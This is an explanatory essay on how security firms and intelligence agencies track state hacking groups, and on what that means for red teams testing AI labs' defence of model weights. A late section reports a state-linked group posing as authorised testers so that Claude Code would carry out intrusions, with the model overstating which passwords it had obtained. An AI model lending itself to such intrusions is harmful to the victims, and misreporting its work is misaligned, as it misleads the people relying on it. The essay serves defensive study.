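# What security firms and intelligence agencies know about state hackers, and how much of it can reach those who test AI labs

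## What does it mean to know a state hacking group?

State hackers break into computers for a government, as officers, soldiers or contractors. Much of their work is spying, in which they copy email and documents and try to stay inside a network unnoticed for months or years. The security industry often calls their groups advanced persistent threats, or APTs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, advises against that term in its glossary *Cyber Threats to Elections* and points readers to "intrusion set" instead.

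Two kinds of organisation watch state hackers closely. Security firms such as Mandiant (now part of Google), CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell protection and clean-up services, so they encounter state hackers inside their customers' networks. Intelligence agencies such as America's National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ intercept communications and break into the hackers' own systems. Both produce threat intelligence, which is organised knowledge about who attackers are, whom they target, and what tools and methods they use. But "knowing" a group can mean anything from recognising a file it once used to having the name of the colonel who gives the orders.

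### An invented break-in

The company and the hackers below are invented, but many of the details come from a real campaign in which one group broke into at least 70 organisations in 37 countries. Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of the American firm Palo Alto Networks, described the campaign in February 2026.

A company in northern Europe builds ship engines, some of them for navies. On another continent, a captain in a military intelligence service receives an order to get the drawings of its newest engine. The captain's team rents a machine in Singapore under a false name to use as a command server, the computer through which attackers control infected machines and collect stolen data. The team connects to it indirectly, first through a service that lends out ordinary home internet connections and then through a second rented machine, so anyone who inspects the Singapore server sees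 only the second machine's address.

Next they email a clerk in the purchasing department about a reorganisation of the company's offices. She follows the link and opens the file, which installs a small program. Every few hours the program sends a short message to Singapore to show that it is still running, which analysts call beaconing. A sergeant on the team uses the program to steal an administrator's password. He logs in to the file server at three in the morning, ten in the morning his time, packs the drawings into an encrypted archive and sends them out over three nights. On the second night the machine between him and Singapore fails. He doesn't notice, and for eleven minutes he is connected directly to Singapore from an internet provider in his own country.

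Five months later the company's security software flags the program, and the company calls in a security firm.

### Four places to look

The engine maker's machines hold the program, a record of the odd login at three in the morning, and perhaps a history of the commands the sergeant typed. Ordinary records can be this detailed. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a manual from the US standards institute NIST, lists running processes, user accounts, file names and fingerprints, and network connections among the things a computer's logs and settings may show. A security firm gets such records through telemetry and incident response. Telemetry is the stream of records that security products and online services continuously send to the firm that runs them. It comes from every customer at once, so the firm can quickly check whether the same program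 has turned up elsewhere. Incident response is a firm's investigation and clean-up inside a victim's network after a break-in. It covers only one victim but goes much deeper. An intelligence agency normally sees what is on these machines only if the engine maker or the security firm chooses to share it.

When traffic between the machines crosses the edge of the company's network, a security firm can record its addresses, times and volumes, though encryption usually hides the content. An intelligence agency with access to the right cable or provider might also watch the parts of the route that never touch the victim's network. This is part of signals intelligence, which is intelligence that a government gets by intercepting communications or breaking into foreign computers.

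The command server holds the team's tools and connection records, the drawings until someone collects them, and very possibly files from other victims. The hosting company can hand over records, and in this story it does, which is how the firm learns of the eleven minutes. Police can demand them. A private firm that broke into the server would be committing a crime in the United States and most other countries. An agency may have the legal power to break in, and could then copy whatever the hackers had stolen, which is known as fourth-party collection. Jurisdiction slows everyone down. Unit 42 suspects that the group it tracked rented servers in the United States, Britain and Singapore partly so that investigators would need several authorities to cooperate.

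The last source is the captain's office, which holds the written order, the list of targets, the sergeant's real name and the chat in which he complains about the broken connection. None of this crosses the engine maker's network, so a firm learns of it only through a leak or a slip. The eleven minutes are a modest slip that reveals only a country and an internet provider. An agency can get everything if it has tapped the office's communications, broken into its computers or recruited someone who works there. It may also have nothing, and may not even have heard of this unit.

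### From traces to a name

The firm's analysts now sort what they have. Some of it is indicators, which are concrete traces such as a file fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents), a domain name or an internet address. The captain can replace the Singapore server in an afternoon, and the indicator then no longer helps spot the next break-in. A technique is a method the attacker repeats, such as logging in at night with an administrator's stolen password. Techniques stay useful longer because a team has to change its habits to get rid of them.

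Suppose telemetry shows the same program at a shipyard in another country. Under Unit 42's published rules, two related events are normally the minimum for an "activity cluster", a set of traces that seem to belong together. The analysts must write down why they think the link is more than coincidence, but they don't need any idea who is responsible. If they watch the cluster for about six months and become confident that a single actor is behind it, they promote it to a numbered temporary group. To give the group a proper name, they need high confidence and evidence from several reliable sources, including more than one item on each of the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims. Mandiant's practice is similar. Its "uncategorised" clusters grow and merge, and some eventually become named groups.

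This can take a long time even when an attack gets worldwide attention. In 2020 hackers got into many organisations through SolarWinds software. Mandiant soon published what it knew under the label UNC2452, but only many months later did it merge that cluster with APT29, a group it already knew (Collier and Ronis, 2023, *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*).

Attribution is the judgement that a particular group, unit or government carried out an intrusion. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three things that people mean by it, which are finding the machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In the engine case, the machines are the Singapore server and those behind it, the person is the sergeant, and the responsible party is the government that employs him. Each needs evidence that the others don't supply. Computer forensics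 cannot settle who sat at a keyboard, because somebody else may have been using the account. Who bears responsibility is partly a legal and political question.

Private firms can sometimes identify the unit behind a hacking group. Lin describes Mandiant's 2013 report on a group the firm called APT1. Mandiant traced large volumes of traffic to Shanghai internet providers and found that most of the remote sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It then compared the hackers' apparent mission, resources and location with what it could learn about Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, including the unit's recruiting and a memo about a special fibre-optic line. Mandiant concluded with high confidence that APT1 was Unit 61398. The only alternative it allowed for was that another secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates.

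APT1 is an unusually favorable example, though. A group's techniques change slowly, but they often don't distinguish it from other groups. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) counted how many hacking groups in two public collections do anything that no other group does. In ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, only 34% of 152 groups had a technique of their own. 73% had software of their own, but in the larger collection, Malpedia, only 24% of 800 groups did. Combining the collections and adding further techniques and exploited flaws from the underlying reports still left 64% of groups with nothing unique to them. These public records are rather coarse. A firm's private files contain exact commands and configurations, which probably identify a group better, but outsiders can't check how much better.

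Firms also don't publish everything they conclude, so a vague public report is poor evidence that the firm's own knowledge was vague. In a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), two people said that a draft of Palo Alto Networks' February report had tied the campaign to Beijing. The published version refers only to a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". The two people said executives ordered the change after China banned the firm's software, because they feared retaliation against staff or clients. The firm denied any connection with the ban.

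### One group, many names

If the shipyard buys its protection from a competing security firm, that firm will start its own cluster from the traces found at the shipyard and give it another name. The two clusters may describe the same team or two teams that share a program, and neither firm can tell which without seeing the other's records.

MITRE's *APT29* (2017), a catalogue entry that MITRE has kept updating, lists 14 other names for the group, including Cozy Bear, The Dukes, NOBELIUM and Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments tie the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gave it another name, ICE RELIC. Governments also have trouble matching hacking activity to the industry's names. In a warning about Chinese state hackers issued with other American and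 foreign agencies, CISA (2025), the American civilian cyber defence agency, could say only that the activity "overlaps with" what industry calls Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA and RedMike, among other names.

Some of this is marketing. But a good part of the confusion arises because, as Google Threat Intelligence Group points out, no two organisations see exactly the same things, so their groups rarely correspond one to one. CrowdStrike reports that its analysts and Microsoft's have matched their names for more than 80 adversaries, though Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* complains that the field still lacks a shared public naming scheme independent of any vendor. Forcing groups together under one name also causes problems. Collier and Ronis give the example of "Winnti", which lost its meaning as different organisations attached it to loosely related activity.

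### Five questions

So it is better to ask what a firm or an agency knows about a group's victims, its methods, the people and unit behind it, its purpose, and what it will do next than to ask whether it "knows" the group. In the table, the firm has finished its work at the engine maker, and a foreign agency is reading the messages in the captain's office.

| Question | The security firm | The agency |
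|---|---|---|
| Which victims? | The engine maker, plus any customer where the same program turns up | Everyone on the captain's target list, customer or not |
| Which methods? | The program itself and many of the sergeant's commands | Whatever the team happens to mention about its tools |
| Which people and unit? | A country, from the eleven-minute slip | The captain, the sergeant and their unit |
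| What purpose? | A guess: to copy the engine, or to find a weakness in naval ships | The reason in the order, if anyone wrote one down |
| What next? | A forecast from past habits | The next target, if someone reads the message in time |

The agency knows more than the firm in most rows, but the firm knows more about methods. It can reconstruct what the sergeant did each night, step by step, while a message that the engine job is finished doesn't tell the agency how he did it. The agency would have nothing in its column without access to the office, and neither would the firm if the engine maker bought its protection elsewhere. Someone also has to connect the two columns. The agency may know the captain's name for years without linking him to the firm's cluster, until someone notices the same Singapore address in both sets of files.

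The two trades also try to learn different things. ODNI counts foreign actors' programmes, intentions, and research and development as cyber threat intelligence, along with their tactics. The NIST manual by Johnson and colleagues is for network defenders, and the reports it describes mostly cover actors, their methods and the systems they target.

The real campaign behind the invented break-in shows how uneven a firm's answers can be. Unit 42 could count victims by country and ministry. It could describe the group's methods in detail, including a concealment program that hides any file whose name begins with "swsecret". It had almost nothing to publish about the people involved beyond one attacker's nickname, "JackMa". It inferred the group's purpose largely from timing, such as the probing of at least 200 Honduran government addresses a month before an election in which both candidates had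 signalled openness to restoring relations with Taiwan. The best clue to what the group would do next was its reconnaissance of government systems associated with 155 countries, which leaves a very long list of possible targets.

### What a tester needs

At a company that develops advanced AI, the equivalent of the engine drawings is the model weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without the company's permission and remove its safeguards. A lab that wants to find out whether it could keep its weights from a foreign government can hire a tester, a person or team (also called a red team) authorised to attack its systems to measure their security.

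A tester who knows nothing about state hackers can still find holes, but the result measures how well the lab withstands that tester's own habits and patience. To learn how the lab would fare against the captain and the sergeant, the tester has to work as they do. Banks already undergo intelligence-led testing based on this idea. In an introduction to its catalogue, MITRE lists APT29's known techniques alongside the defences that might stop each one and the records that might reveal it. A tester can use the same list to plan an attack. A lab can try out on itself, for instance, several methods that MITRE records. APT29 has guessed the password of a dormant account and enrolled its own device for that account's extra login check, has switched off audit logging for selected accounts before stealing their email, and has routed its traffic through home connections, typically ones with addresses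 close to the victim's.

Of the five questions, the one about methods matters most to someone testing an AI lab. Purpose and likely next moves come next, because they affect whether a group would try to steal model weights at all and how long it would keep trying. The captain's name is nearly useless to a tester. The finding that so few groups have a technique of their own matters little here, since a tester who imitates a common technique covers many groups at once.

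The thin record is a bigger handicap. Saha and colleagues found that half the groups in ATT&CK have 14 or fewer techniques listed, and four have none. Every entry also depends on someone catching the hackers and publishing what they found. If a government reserves its best methods for its hardest targets, a tester is least likely to find those methods on a public list.

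## What can security firms see, and what do they miss?

A security firm can study only hackers who leave traces in records it can obtain. The six most important kinds of record differ in who holds them, how soon they disappear, and which of the five questions (victims, methods, people, purpose and next moves) they help to answer.

| Source | What it records | Who holds it | How long it usually lasts | Helps with |
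|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on customers' computers | Programs started, commands, file changes, connections | The security vendor, for its customer | 7 to 30 days in full, alerts for 180 days or more | Victims, methods |
| Incident response | Copies of disks and memory, and any logs the victim kept | The victim and the firm it hired | As long as the contract allows | Methods, sometimes purpose |
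| Email and sign-in records | Senders, links and attachments; time, device and address of each login | The email or login provider, and its customer | Days to months, depending on the subscription | Victims, methods, purpose |
| Cloud logs | Commands given to a cloud service | The cloud provider and its customer | Often 90 days by default | Methods, what the hackers took |
| Shared malware collections | Suspicious files, with the date and country of upload | The collection's owner and its subscribers | Years | Methods, hints of victims |
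| Internet scanning | How each reachable server responds to a greeting | Scanning companies and security firms | Years | Next moves, sometimes |

None of the six normally reveals the people or the unit, short of a slip like the sergeant's eleven minutes.

### From the clerk's computer to the command server

The software on customers' computers is usually endpoint detection and response, or EDR. It records each program that starts, the command that started it, the files it changes and the addresses it contacts. On the engine maker's file server, it would have recorded the sergeant packing the drawings into an archive at three in the morning. But according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant's annual report on its investigations, EDR products often keep alerts for 180 days or more but the full record of activity for only 7 to 30 days, because storing more is expensive. If nothing set off an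 alert at the time, an analyst who hears of the break-in five months later will probably find no trace of it in the EDR records.

Incident responders copy disks and memory, recover deleted files and line up the logs to reconstruct the whole operation. But they depend on what the victim kept, and Mandiant finds that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. By the time its software flagged the program, an engine maker with 90-day logs would have lost the records of the first night's login and the copying that followed.

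Once an email provider knows that the message to the clerk was malicious, it can look up who else received it, and that list is a good guide to what the hackers want. Sign-in records are becoming more important because hackers increasingly log in with stolen passwords and leave no malicious program to find. CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its yearly *Global Threat Report* that 82% of its detections involved no malware. These records can be short-lived too. Microsoft's login service normally keeps them for seven days on its free plan and thirty on its main paid plans, unless the customer copies them elsewhere.

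Cloud logs list the commands given to a cloud service, such as creating an account or copying a virtual machine, whether they come from a customer or someone using the customer's password. CrowdStrike reports that intrusions in which state-linked groups deliberately targeted cloud systems rose by 266% in 2025. Amazon's cloud shows customers 90 days of administrative commands by default, but it doesn't log who reads individual stored files unless the customer turns that on. If an AI lab stored its model weights there with that setting off, someone might steal them without leaving a record that the files were read.

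The best-known shared malware collection is VirusTotal, which Google owns. Anyone can upload a suspicious file, dozens of antivirus products check it, and paying subscribers can search the collection and download what they find. A firm that has the engine maker's program can look for older files with similar code, and may find an early version that somebody in another country uploaded two years ago. Hackers can search the collection too, and a hacker who finds their own program there knows that someone has discovered it.

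Google's analysts clearly get much of their material from outside Mandiant's investigations. They began tracking 714 new malware families in 2025, and Mandiant encountered only 126 of those in its own cases that year. Shared collections are an obvious source for the rest.

Scanning companies such as Censys and Shodan send messages to billions of internet addresses and record the responses. Some attack tools respond distinctively, so a firm can find a command server without any help from a victim, occasionally before the hackers have used it. The firm still doesn't know whom the server is for, and a well-made server responds like an ordinary website unless the visitor has the right key. For years scanners looked especially for Cobalt Strike's Beacon, because many criminals and state hackers used copies of the same commercial program. Mandiant found Beacon in 28% of its investigations in 2021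 and 2% in 2025, so one of the easier ways to find a hostile server is now much less useful.

### Arriving afterwards, watching live, running the platform

Mandiant, the best-known incident response firm, investigates breaches after they happen. Its consultants see far fewer victims than a vendor with software on millions of machines, but they examine each one in great detail. In 2025 they encountered 288 groups, including many clusters without a proper name. Analysts judged that 16% of the groups, about 46, were motivated by espionage, and couldn't determine a motive for another 37%. Google, which owns Mandiant, has a wider threat intelligence group that opened files on 83 campaigns that year. Mandiant had investigated incidents in 35 of them, so Google learned of more than half from other sources.

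CrowdStrike's main product is EDR software, so its analysts can watch the sergeant's commands arrive and disconnect the file server while he is still typing. The company says only that it collects "trillions" of events from computers, cloud systems, logins and networks. It tracks 281 named adversaries, including criminals and activists as well as states, and named 24 of them in 2025. Live access makes the firm good at learning hackers' methods, particularly small habits that logs don't preserve, such as how a hacker corrects a mistyped command. But it can't see what a hacker does after moving to a machine that doesn't run its software.

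Microsoft operates much of what state hackers attack. If the engine maker uses Microsoft for email and logins, Microsoft has a record of the message to the clerk and of the administrator's account signing in at an odd hour, even if the engine maker never bought a security product. Microsoft can also connect the two events. Its *Digital Defense Report* (2026) argues that some attacks stay invisible when analysts study records from computers, logins, email and networks separately. That is true, though it is also a sales argument for buying everything from Microsoft. Microsoft would see little of an engine maker that ran its email on Google's service.

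These positions overlap more every year. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also do incident response, and Google now has Mandiant's consultants, a cloud platform, a huge email service and VirusTotal. A large firm may hold all six kinds of record, but not all for the same victim, so the full story of a break-in often emerges only after somebody hires an incident responder.

### What 165 trillion signals measure

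Microsoft processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day, blocks 4.7 million new malware files daily, and employs the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers (Microsoft, 2026). It processed 100 trillion signals a day in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), and 78 trillion the year before.

A signal can be as ordinary as a successful login by the account's owner. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) points out that the data behind Microsoft's report come from Xbox and Bing as well as from business services. So the number of signals depends mainly on how many people use Microsoft's products and how much those products log. Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, signals rose by about 65%, but new malware blocks rose by only about 4%, from 4.5 million a day. Logins and accounts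 that looked risky fell from the 38 million a day that Microsoft (2025) reported to 31 million.

Very few of these records concern state hackers. Among attacks whose motive Microsoft knew, at least 52% were for money and 4% were purely for espionage. The best state hackers also try to look like ordinary users, so a successful operation may produce fewer unusual records than a clumsy criminal one. A firm that has the record of the sergeant's slip and understands it knows more about the captain than a firm with a trillion records of blocked spam.

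Counts of groups are only slightly more informative, because each firm counts something different. Google tracks more than 5,000 clusters, many of them fragments not yet merged, while CrowdStrike tracks 281 named adversaries. Windows Report's *In the latest Digital Defense Report, Microsoft says it sees 78 trillion* (2024) reports that Microsoft tracks more than 1,500 groups, over 600 of them working for states. The eighteenfold gap between Google's and CrowdStrike's counts therefore doesn't measure the difference in what they know. A more useful figure would be the number of state groups whose operations a firm has recently reconstructed from inside a victim's network. Mandiant's count of about 46 espionage clusters comes closest, but it doesn't show how complete each reconstruction was.

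### How long hackers stay, and who notices

*M-Trends 2026* rests on more than 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025. Its best-known statistic is the dwell time, the number of days between the first sign of hackers in a network and their detection. The median was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. In espionage cases it was 122 days, about four months. (North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities also lasted a median of 122 days.)

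The 14-day figure is a poor guide to how long spies go undetected, because it includes many criminals who don't want to stay hidden for long. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. Even 122 days is probably too low for espionage in general, because Mandiant can measure only the break-ins that somebody discovered and then paid it to investigate. Its sample excludes any team that has been reading a ministry's email since 2021 without being discovered.

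Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. An outside organisation gave the first warning in 34%, down from 43%. In the remaining 14%, the attackers told the victim, usually with a ransom note.

The share of break-ins that victims found themselves rose from 6% in 2011 to 62% in 2017, but had fallen to 37% by 2022. In Mandiant's cases from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it rose from 41% to 60% in a single year. Some of that rise must reflect changes in who hired Mandiant, rather than better security.

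Mandiant does not report how many of the outside warnings came from governments. It puts police, national computer emergency teams, security companies and industry partners in one category, so governments gave the first warning in at most 34% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. Even a finer breakdown might not show where the warnings originated, since an intelligence agency that spots a victim may pass the warning through the police or a security firm. Mandiant also does not publish separate figures for who discovered espionage break-ins. In its closest figures, which exclude ransomware, victims found 53% of the break-ins, outsiders found 37% and attackers still announced 10%.

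### Machines that can't run security software

Edge devices sit where an organisation's network meets the internet. They include routers, firewalls and the VPN boxes through which employees connect from home. Most run a stripped-down operating system on which the owner can't install EDR. They have little storage, so they keep few logs, and restarting one may wipe any evidence in its memory. Many owners have no complete list of their edge devices.

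State hackers often target edge devices. CrowdStrike found that 40% of the vulnerabilities that China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in these devices, and Microsoft expects attacks on them to be among the most significant threats of the coming year. Patches often come too late. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 hackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the manufacturer released a fix. One Chinese espionage group, UNC5221, used two previously unknown flaws in the same VPN product within three months.

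Some groups now do nearly all their work on these devices. UNC5807, whose activity largely matches what others call Salt Typhoon, breaks into telephone companies' routers and creates its own administrator accounts. The routers have a built-in function for copying passing traffic, which engineers use to find faults. The hackers use it to collect passwords that older systems send unencrypted, and then to copy the communications they want. They may never touch an employee's computer, in which case even a very good EDR product would not detect them.

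The BRICKSTORM campaign exploited this blind spot and a second one. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives hackers continuing access, and a suspected Chinese group that Mandiant calls UNC6201 planted it on network appliances. The hackers probably captured administrators' passwords there and used them to log in to the system that manages the victim's virtual machines. Virtual machines are simulated computers, and many companies run dozens of them on one physical machine under control software called a hypervisor, which often can't run EDR either. The group copied the virtual machines that held everyone's passwords and read the copies' disks without turning the copies on, so the security software inside them couldn't raise an alarm.

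In BRICKSTORM cases, Mandiant found that hackers went undetected for an average of 393 days. In a break-in of that length, a company that keeps logs for 90 days has lost the records of roughly the first ten months, and one that keeps them for 360 days has still lost about the first month. Investigators may then be able to describe what the hackers did towards the end but not how they got in. The victim can't be sure it has closed the hole, and anyone testing an AI lab lacks the details needed to imitate the entry. Another suspected state group, which stayed hidden for several years, made investigation harder by editing login records, changing the dates on files and deleting its programs from disk while they kept running in memory.

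Security firms can still detect some of these attacks. Mandiant found BRICKSTORM and described the copying of virtual machines in enough detail for a tester to try it. Firms can watch traffic around a router even when they can't look inside it, and a victim can send its routers' logs to a separate store where the hackers can't erase them. The bigger problem is delay. When a method takes a year to surface, a tester who relies on published reports may be practicing a year-old attack.

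### Non-customers and the hackers' own side

What a security firm knows about state hacking depends partly on who its customers are. Exile groups, small newspapers and the ministries of poor countries are likely targets for spies, but they rarely buy EDR or pay for consultants. Microsoft and Google see some of the attacks on them through their email services. Other firms might learn of an attack only if a victim uploads a file to VirusTotal or the hackers use the same server against a paying customer. Because firms have different customers, their lists of victims overlap less than their similar reports suggest.

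Security firms can't see the orders that state hackers receive, and having more customers wouldn't change that. A firm can infer the hackers' working hours from login times and their purpose from what they copy. But if it detects them on the third night, it can't tell whether they were ordered to steal the designs for one engine or everything the company has.

### AI labs as a newer source

Hackers who use an AI company's chatbot or coding assistant send part of their work to that company's computers. The company may have the text of the conversation, the user's IP address, and account and payment details, which may be false. It can see a hacker choosing targets or fixing a broken program before anything reaches a victim.

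Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed case so far in November 2025. Two months earlier, it had noticed a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few. Its operators told the model that they worked for a security firm carrying out authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a handful of decisions.

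A security firm investigating one of those thirty organisations would have found one break-in, or a failed attempt that it had no reason to investigate further. Anthropic could see the attempts together, including the failures, along with the instructions behind them. It could also see the model's mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. This evidence helps analysts work out the attackers' purpose and next moves, which is where security firms are weakest. But Anthropic published none of the usual indicators, such as server addresses or file fingerprints, so outsiders couldn't match the group to their own records or check the attribution.

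OpenAI's reports also show some of what happens on the hackers' side. In June 2025 it described a Russian-speaking malware author, not necessarily a state hacker, who opened a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to a program and then abandoned the account. In February 2026 it reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit internal status reports on covert campaigns against critics of the government. Those campaigns involved propaganda and harassment more than hacking, but a security firm would normally never see internal reports like these.

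It is uncertain how much more of this the labs will see. Microsoft treats the Anthropic case as an early step, followed by real attacks in July 2026 in which AI systems acted largely on their own, but its 2026 report also finds that the volume of such activity is still low and that people direct most complex intrusions. Hackers can also use other models. Google reported in November 2025 that the Russian military group APT28 had used malware that requested commands from Qwen, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, through the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Those requests left records with Hugging Face, but a group that runs such a model on its own computers leaves none with any AI company. Microsoft estimates that the group gives up only about seven months of AI progress in orchestrating attacks. A well-funded intelligence service could easily accept that delay to keep its activity private.

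## How much of state hacking do the firms cover between them?

A security firm misses most of what happens outside its customers' networks and its own services. If different firms miss different things, a buyer who subscribes to several might get a nearly complete picture. To check this, a researcher has to compare the firms' private lists, which is hard because subscribers may not share them with outsiders.

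### Two paid feeds side by side

Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, got around the restriction by placing one of their team as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. The intern did the analysis on the organisation's premises, and the other researchers saw only aggregate results. The team agreed not to name the vendors. Subscriptions to such vendors cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

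The two feeds covered 2013 to 2018 and contained 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators. The vendors name hacking groups differently, so the researchers matched the names using a public list kept by the security expert Florian Roth and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track. For each group, they calculated the share of indicators that appeared in both feeds. The average was 2.8% for internet addresses, 4.0% for domain names and 2.5% for file fingerprints. A few groups accounted for most of the matches. The highest share for any group was 21%, for internet addresses.

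When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it an average of more than a month after the first. The researchers could measure this delay for only 44 indicators (one vendor was first with 16, the other with 28), so the exact average doesn't mean much. Still, almost none of the 44 reached the second feed within a week, which is slow given how easily hackers can replace servers.

They also compared the vendors' feeds with four free ones. In October 2018 the free feeds listed 187,996 internet addresses, and at most 13 of those appeared in the vendors' feeds around that time. This small overlap is less surprising, because free feeds are mostly blacklists of addresses involved in bulk abuse such as password guessing.

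Low overlap bothered customers less than one might expect. In late 2019 the researchers interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. All 14 valued context that helped them understand an attack, but only half mentioned coverage. They liked small, tidy feeds because false alarms waste analysts' time. Vendors have little commercial reason to fill gaps in their coverage if customers complain about false alarms but rarely about missed attacks.

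The study is old and covered only what one customer had bought from two vendors. Nobody seems to have repeated it on paid feeds. Newer work mostly uses public material and also finds little overlap. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) used 16 providers to track the indicators for several software flaws because the providers overlapped so little. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, used a language model to extract data from 12,723 public reports by 1,626 publishers, including some government agencies and news sites. Any two publishers typically overlapped little in the groups they covered and in what they reported about the same group.

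### Estimating what neither firm has

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If 4% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 4% of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works in principle on lists of indicators.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each list 1,000 indicators of state hacking and that 40 appear on both lists. The first firm therefore has 4% of what the second firm found. If the second list is a fair sample of everything there is to find, the first firm has about 4% of everything, and the total is

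1,000 × 1,000 / 40 = 25,000.

Between them the firms have 1,960 different indicators, a little under 8% of that total.

The formula assumes that an indicator's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Security firms' lists almost never meet that condition, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low.

Suppose the first firm sells mostly in Europe and the second mostly in Asia, and the hackers use separate servers on each continent. Only 4,000 indicators exist, 2,000 per continent. Each firm finds 958 on its own continent and 42 on the other. By chance they will then share about 20 on each continent, or 40 in all. The formula still gives 25,000, more than six times too high. Together the firms have almost half of the indicators, but their lists barely match because their customers barely overlap.

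If instead 30 of the 40 shared indicators came from one noisy worldwide attack that no large firm could miss, those 30 would not show how well the firms find quiet attacks. Without them, each list would have 970 indicators, with only ten shared, and the formula would give 970 × 970 / 10, or about 94,000. The estimate of 25,000 would then be far too low. Copying also makes the estimate too low. Bouwman and colleagues noticed that vendors' reports often draw on public posts by independent researchers, so some matches may show only that both vendors read the same post.

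Real feeds probably have both problems, and nobody knows which is worse. The 2.5% to 4.0% figure is good evidence that each vendor was missing a lot of indicators, but it can't be converted into the share of state hacking that the two saw.

### Counting groups and attacks instead

A firm can also know a group well while missing most of its indicators. Suppose the captain's team uses 500 servers in a year and two firms find 20 each. On average, the firms will have fewer than one server in common, yet each may have watched the team at work inside several networks. File fingerprints are even less likely to match, because changing a single byte of a program changes its fingerprint. A team that rebuilds its program for every victim leaves a different fingerprint each time.

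The Bouwman study was limited to 22 groups that both vendors already tracked. The low percentages therefore don't measure how many groups only one vendor knew about, or how many neither did.

Coverage looks much better when measured by counting attacks. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 confirmed attacks from 2010 to 2024 on power companies, hospitals and similar organisations, some by states and some by criminals. Public reports from leading security vendors had a specific link, such as the same malware or the same group, to 42 of the attacks (78%). Adding one other kind of public source raised the figure to 93%.

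But the way the attacks were chosen makes the sources' coverage look better than it is. The study left out an attack unless a public source had published something relevant by the day it happened. It also counted vendor reports published after an attack as coverage. Every attack in the sample had confirmed effects on the victim's operations, which spying usually doesn't have. The study shows that many firms can have information about part of the same attack even when their indicators don't match, but it can't show how many spying operations go unnoticed by all of them.

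Counting groups doesn't settle how much the firms cover either. In the reports that Suarez-Roman and colleagues selected for studying campaigns, 55% of the named groups appeared only once. When most species in a sample appear only once, ecologists expect to find many more, and the same might be true of hacking groups. But some of those names must be duplicates. The researchers merged two names only if at least three of five published lists agreed that they meant the same group, which reduced 205 names to 49. That rule is strict, so it probably left many aliases unmerged.

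### What reaches the public

Most outsiders know only what firms choose to publish. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest surveys of that record. The researchers used a language model and a rule-based tool to extract the main facts from 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023, totalling 24,215 pages. The reports described victims in 154 countries, about 80% of the world's total, and named 446 groups, 263 of which were known to work for states. The ten most active groups accounted for 21.6% of the campaigns. North Korea's Lazarus group came first with 76 campaigns, followed by Russia's APT28 with 64.

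These counts measure published reports rather than hacking itself. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues counted 207 reports for 2020 and 74 for 2023, which they describe as a decline in activity. It seems much more likely that the volunteers who run the largest of their three public archives had fallen behind, since that archive went from 226 reports to 21 over the same years. Suarez-Roman and colleagues warn that their own counts from 2022 onward are incomplete for a similar reason.

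The record is also thin on hackers' techniques, which testers need most. Only 11.6% of the 1,509 reports listed techniques by their codes in MITRE's catalogue. Others describe them in prose, so someone has to read the report closely to work out what the hackers did.

Security firms' public reports seldom cover attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists, charities and the like. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay examined 629 reports by security firms from 2009 to 2018, plus 71 by independent research centres such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. Of the firms' reports, 82 (13%) discussed an attack on civil society and 22 (4%) made it their main subject. Only eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had found signs of such spyware in dozens of countries.

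Those percentages alone don't prove bias, since nobody knows what share of all state hacking targets civil society. The case study of APT28 is stronger evidence because it compares the reports with data on the group's targets. When the security firm SecureWorks investigated one of the group's email campaigns in 2016, it found that 36% of the targets belonged to civil society, second only to the military. Citizen Lab put the share at 21% in another campaign. Yet of 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. Anyone who relied on those reports would think the group only occasionally targeted journalists and activists.

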